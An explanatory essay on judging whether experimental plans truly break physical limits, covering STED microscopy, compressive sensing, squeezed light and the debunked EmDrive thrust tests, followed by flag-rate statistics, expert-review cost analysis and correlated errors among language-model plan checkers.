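A ring at 100 times the saturation intensity reduces 214 nm to 214/√101, or about 21 nm. Sahl and Hell give 20–40 nm as typical for STED, and 2.4 nm for glowing defects in diamond.

Abbe's limit on resolution assumes that the signal is proportional to the light and that all molecules in the spot glow together. STED uses a nonlinear response instead, but the limit on focusing still holds for both beams.

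A plan that uses STED still needs its own calculation. Suppose the dye's saturation intensity is 10 megawatts per square centimetre and the ring covers 0.2 square micrometres. Reaching 100 times saturation takes 2 watts at the sample while the beam is on. A continuous beam of 100 milliwatts reaches only five times saturation, which gives a resolution of 87 nm. The plan to separate proteins 30 nm apart is still impossible with that laser, but the limit is now the apparatus.

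Other plans claim to beat the diffraction limit by sharpening a bright image with software. Bechhoefer shows that the resolvable distance then shrinks only as N^(−1/4), where N is the number of photons, so a tenfold improvement takes 10,000 times as many. For STED the exponent is −1/2, so the same improvement takes 100 times as many photons in its ring-shaped beam. A plan that promises 21 nm resolution is therefore credible if it uses a strong STED beam, but almost never if it relies on sharpening alone.

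A checker can also apply the right formula to the wrong quantity. Abbe's formula gives the smallest distance at which an ordinary microscope can separate two molecules, but following one isolated molecule to within 5 nm with that microscope only requires locating it. If each photon gives the molecule's position with a spread of 100 nm, the average of N photons has a spread of 100/√N nm, so 400 photons are enough. Applying Abbe's formula to this plan would raise a false alarm.

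### Fewer samples and quieter light

The sampling theorem assumes evenly spaced samples and no knowledge of the signal beyond its highest frequency. At 500 evenly spaced samples a second, cosines of 100 and 400 Hz give identical samples. One extra sample a millisecond after the start distinguishes them, because the 100 Hz cosine is then at 0.81 and the 400 Hz cosine is at −0.81.

Irregular timing helps a lot when the signal is sparse, meaning it has only a few frequencies, even unknown ones. Three tones have nine unknowns, because each has a frequency, a strength and a phase. If there is little noise, a few dozen irregularly timed samples over one second can be enough to recover them, whereas the usual rule for tones up to 500 Hz requires more than 1,000. This technique, called compressive sensing, wouldn't work for the muscle recording, because muscle activity is not sparse.

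The photon shot noise limit has a similar exception. The 1/√N rule assumes that photons arrive independently. In squeezed light their arrivals are correlated, so the property the instrument measures fluctuates less and another property fluctuates more. The LIGO gravitational-wave detectors have used squeezed light since 2019. Squeezing by 10 decibels cuts the variance to a tenth, so a precision of 0.1 per cent would take 100,000 photons instead of a million.

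Losing photons undoes much of this gain because it makes the arrivals random again. If a detector registers only half the photons, the variance is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.55 of its ordinary value, and the noise falls by 26 per cent. A plan that relies on squeezed light should therefore state how much light it expects to lose.

### A thruster that seemed to work

The EmDrive is a closed, tapered metal cavity containing microwaves. Its supporters claim it pushes itself without expelling anything, which conservation of momentum forbids for a closed box with nothing outside to push against. A device that emits a beam of light gets a push of at most its power divided by the speed of light, or 3.3 micronewtons per kilowatt.

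Several tests nevertheless found a larger force. *Anomalous Thrust Production from an RF Test Device* reports that a NASA group measured about 91 micronewtons from a tapered cavity in 2014. The group later ran a cavity in vacuum at 40, 60 and 80 watts, nine times in each of two opposite directions. White, March and colleagues report a thrust of 1.2 millinewtons per kilowatt in *Measurement of Impulsive Thrust from a Closed Radio Frequency Cavity in Vacuum*, about 360 times what a beam of light could produce.

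White and colleagues mounted the cavity on a pendulum and measured how far it moved. The amplifier's heat sink was also on the pendulum, and as it warmed, it expanded and shifted the centre of gravity. This moved the pendulum in the same direction as the supposed thrust, in both orientations. In vacuum, the heat signal was slightly larger than the thrust signal. They separated the two by shape, reasoning that thrust starts abruptly and heating builds up slowly. In one run at 60 watts, the pendulum moved about 10 micrometres, and they attributed 3.77 micrometres of that to a thrust of 106 micronewtons. Another way of separating the signals gave 124 micronewtons.

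The separate runs give further reasons for doubt. In the forward direction, the average force was 108 micronewtons at 60 watts and 104 at 80 watts, so a third more power produced no more force. With the cavity reversed, the average at 60 watts was 64 micronewtons. The stated uncertainty of each run was 6 micronewtons, far too small to explain the difference between the two directions.

White and colleagues also ran a control with the cavity pointing along the pendulum arm, so that thrust could not turn the pendulum, and saw only a slow drift. This control could not separate thrust from the suspected thermal error, because turning the assembly also changed the direction in which the heat sink expanded. White and colleagues recommended that future tests use a balance immune to thermal shifts.

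Critics suggested other sources of a false signal. The website Centauri Dreams (2017) pointed out that air trapped in the cavity could bulge its end plates in a vacuum and shift the centre of gravity. According to New Atlas, a group led by Martin Tajmar at the Dresden University of Technology suspected in 2018 that the power cables were interacting with the Earth's magnetic field. The suspicion was reasonable, because a field of 50 microtesla exerts a force of up to 50 micronewtons on 20 cm of unpaired wire carrying 5 amperes. But NASA's cables were twisted in pairs, which largely cancels this force.

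The Dresden group then rebuilt the NASA configuration and found that the thrust was a thermal effect, according to *In a comprehensive new test, the EmDrive fails to generate any thrust* (2021). Tajmar says in New Atlas that heat warped the fastenings on the balance and moved its zero point. In its final design, the group hung the thruster from a bearing, which removed most of the thermal drift, and powered it from an onboard battery. *High-Accuracy Thrust Measurements of the EMDrive and Elimination of False-Positive Effects* (2021) reports no thrust at any of the frequencies tested. Any remaining force had to be smaller than that of a light beam of the same power, which rules out the earlier results by at least two orders of magnitude.

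STED and the EmDrive would both have triggered a check, but a checker could have told them apart before either experiment. STED relies on stimulated emission, which was already established physics in 1994, and the formula predicts how the resolution should change with the ring's brightness. For the EmDrive, White and colleagues proposed that the cavity pushes against fluctuations of the quantum vacuum. No independent experiment had shown that a device can do this, so the proposed mechanism needed as much proof as the thrust itself.

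Reviewers should reject a plan to steer a satellite with an EmDrive, but a plan to test whether the device produces thrust is physically possible. The test needs a balance designed so that heating effects are not mistaken for thrust.

### From a flag to a decision

The following procedure separates the two kinds of case. It leaves the initial burden of proof with the checker, as the patent office does.

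1. Name the limit, the quantity it bounds and the margin by which the plan exceeds it.
2. List the assumptions behind the limit. For Abbe's formula these include a linear response and no prior knowledge of the object.
3. Ask which assumption the plan drops, and by what mechanism. The answer should name a process that people have demonstrated elsewhere, such as stimulated emission. "Advanced processing" is not a mechanism.
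4. Recalculate the limit without that assumption, using the plan's own equipment.
5. Choose one of the four actions below.

| Finding | Action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The plan drops no assumption, and the margin exceeds the uncertainty of the inputs | Reject, and attach the calculation | A radar behind a metal plate |
| The verdict depends on a value that the plan omits | Return it with a question | A STED plan that doesn't give the power of the ring beam |
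| The plan names a known mechanism, but its use here is unfamiliar | Send it to an expert | STED with a dye that nobody has used for it |
| The doubt concerns one quantity that is cheap to measure | Run a pilot | A balance that may respond to heat |

The author may know of a mechanism that the plan leaves out. Before finally rejecting the plan, the laboratory should ask once, "Which assumption of this limit does your method avoid?" A language model will usually produce some answer, so the mechanism it names also has to go through the fourth step.

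A pilot is worth running only if its result could change the decision. For the STED plan, researchers could find the saturation intensity by brightening the ring in stages and recording how much the dye's glow falls. For the thruster, they could replace the cavity with a heater of the same power and change nothing else. If the pendulum moves as before, heat explains the signal.

NASA has recommended a pilot of this kind for mechanical thrusters, which use spinning or oscillating masses. Millis and Thomas (2006) explain that friction can make such devices appear to produce a net force. They advise reviewers to require a minimal proof before corresponding further, such as a pendulum that stays deflected while the device runs. A 5 kg device with a real thrust of 1 newton would hold a 2 m pendulum about 4 cm to one side. The test has to suit the claim, though. A force of 100 micronewtons on a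 10 kg assembly would move a 1 m pendulum by only a micrometre. Forces this small are why the EmDrive tests needed a delicate balance and why heat could distort the readings.

### How many flags are right

The procedure takes time, and most flags may be false. If a laboratory receives 1,000 plans, 50 of them impossible, a check with 80 per cent recall and a false-alarm rate of 21 per cent would correctly flag about 40 plans and wrongly flag about 200.

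| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible plans | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound plans | about 200 | about 750 | 950 |
| Total | about 240 | about 760 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 240 flags are correct, so a flagged plan has about a 17 per cent chance of being impossible. That is still higher than the 5 per cent chance before the check, which falls to 1.3 per cent if the plan passes.

Both rates come from *PHYSDOX*, but from different checks. The 21 per cent is an average over four models and includes "minor issue" labels, while the 80 per cent is the recall of DeepSeek V4 Flash with a majority vote and counts only "fatal" labels. A laboratory that acts only on "fatal" labels can expect a false-alarm rate below 21 per cent.

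Counting any label other than "valid" as a flag puts DeepSeek V4 Flash's recall and false-alarm rate on the same definition. Liu and colleagues report that it labelled 14.9 per cent of the fatal protocols "minor" and 5.3 per cent "valid", so its recall is 94.7 per cent. Its false-alarm rate was 31.9 per cent. Among the 1,000 plans, it would catch all but three of the 50 impossible ones, but it would also flag about 303 sound ones, so fewer than one flag in seven would be right. A stricter prompt would change these numbers again.

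### What a second look is worth

Suppose an experiment costs $50,000 and an expert charges $500 to check a plan. Rejecting all 240 flagged plans avoids spending $2 million on the 40 impossible ones, but also discards 200 sound plans. Having the expert check all 240 costs $120,000. If the expert is always right, the laboratory avoids the same $2 million and keeps the 200 sound plans, at $600 per sound plan kept.

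For a single plan, let p be the probability that it is impossible, C the cost of the experiment, e the expert's fee and v what a sound experiment is worth beyond its cost. The average gain from each choice is:

- reject the plan: 0;
- run the experiment: (1 − p)v − pC;
- ask the expert first, and run it if the expert approves: (1 − p)v − e.

Asking the expert is better than running the experiment unchecked when pC is greater than e. For a flagged plan, pC is 50,000/6, or about 8,300 dollars, far more than the fee. Asking is also better than rejecting the plan when (1 − p)v is greater than e, which here means that a sound experiment must be worth at least 600 dollars more than it costs. A 50,000-dollar experiment expected to gain less than that is probably not worth running.

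Experts make mistakes. If the expert wrongly approves one impossible plan in 20 and wrongly rejects one sound plan in 20, two of the 40 impossible plans go ahead, wasting 100,000 dollars, and the laboratory loses ten of the 200 sound plans, which is still much better than losing all 200.

The same rule applies to plans that the check has passed. Having an expert look at them too is worth the fee when p exceeds e/C.

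| Cost of the experiment | Fee is worth paying if p exceeds | Flagged plans (p = 17%) | Passed plans (p = 1.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 dollars | 1% | Ask the expert | Ask, but the gain is small |
| 5,000 dollars | 10% | Ask the expert | Run |
| 1,000 dollars | 50% | Run | Run |

If each experiment costs 50,000 dollars, checking the 760 passed plans costs 380,000 dollars and can save at most 500,000. A few wrong rejections among the 750 sound plans could cancel that gain, so the laboratory might prefer to check only the most expensive plans. If each experiment costs 1,000 dollars, the expert costs more than the check is likely to save, and the experiment serves as the pilot. The cost C must include everything a failed experiment uses up, such as a rare sample or a month on a shared instrument. This comparison covers only wasted resources, so a plan that could injure somebody needs a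 safety review regardless of cost.

### Why a second model may add little

A second language model is much cheaper than an expert. If it also misses 20 per cent of impossible plans, independently of the first model, only 2 of the 50 get past both. But some faults are hard for every model, so the two models may miss the same plans, and more than 2 could get through.

Suppose that 10 of the 50 impossible plans have a hidden fault, which any model misses 80 per cent of the time, and that the other 40 have an obvious one, which any model misses 5 per cent of the time. One model then misses 8 + 2 = 10 plans, the same 20 per cent as before. Two models both miss

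10 × 0.8² + 40 × 0.05² = 6.5

plans on average. The second model catches 3.5 of the 10 that got past the first, instead of 8.

| Number of models | Missed by all, if errors are independent | Missed by all, if some faults are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 3.3 |

A weaker check of a different kind can help more than a second model. A calculation that catches only 50 per cent of impossible plans, but finds hidden faults as easily as obvious ones, would reduce the 10 misses to 5. A second model would leave more than 5, even though it catches 80 per cent of impossible plans when used alone.

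The second model also adds false alarms. Their number rises from about 200 to 357 if the laboratory investigates every plan that either model flags and the two models' false alarms are independent. Checking the extra flags costs about 80,000 dollars in expert fees. Catching 3.5 more impossible plans saves 175,000 dollars, so the second model still pays for itself, but its net benefit of about 95,000 dollars is less than a third of what it would be if the models' errors were independent.

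Direct evidence shows that language models share errors, though it doesn't come from feasibility checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models agreed substantially more often when they were more accurate, and when they had the same developer or architecture. Choosing the two most accurate models may therefore be a poor way to get two independent opinions.

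Changing the type of model does not necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models at grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, and combining the two kinds of judge brought only small gains. The study could not determine the cause, but its possible explanations include unstated conventions in the grading and similarities in training.

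In *PHYSDOX*, models differed in which types of fault they found. With majority votes, GPT-5.5 caught 24 of 27 temperature faults and DeepSeek V4 Flash caught 18. For converter resolution, DeepSeek V4 Flash caught 25 of 27 faults and GPT-5.5 caught 20. Pairing them might help with these two types. For signals weaker than the noise, GPT-5.5 missed 8 of 27 and DeepSeek V4 Flash missed 10. The recall figures alone don't show how many of these protocols both models missed, which could be anywhere from zero to eight.

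False alarms can be correlated as well. A laboratory might decide to stop a plan only if two models flag it. If the models' errors were independent, this would cut the 200 false alarms to 42 while still catching 32 of the 50 impossible plans. But if both models apply Abbe's formula without checking whether its assumptions hold, both will flag the STED plan, and their agreement will make the false alarm more convincing.

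A laboratory can measure how often two checks miss the same plans by running both on plans whose faults it already knows. If each check misses 10 of 50 such plans and their errors are independent, both should miss about two of the same plans. If they miss seven of the same plans, the laboratory should replace one of the checks with a calculation, a simulation or a person.
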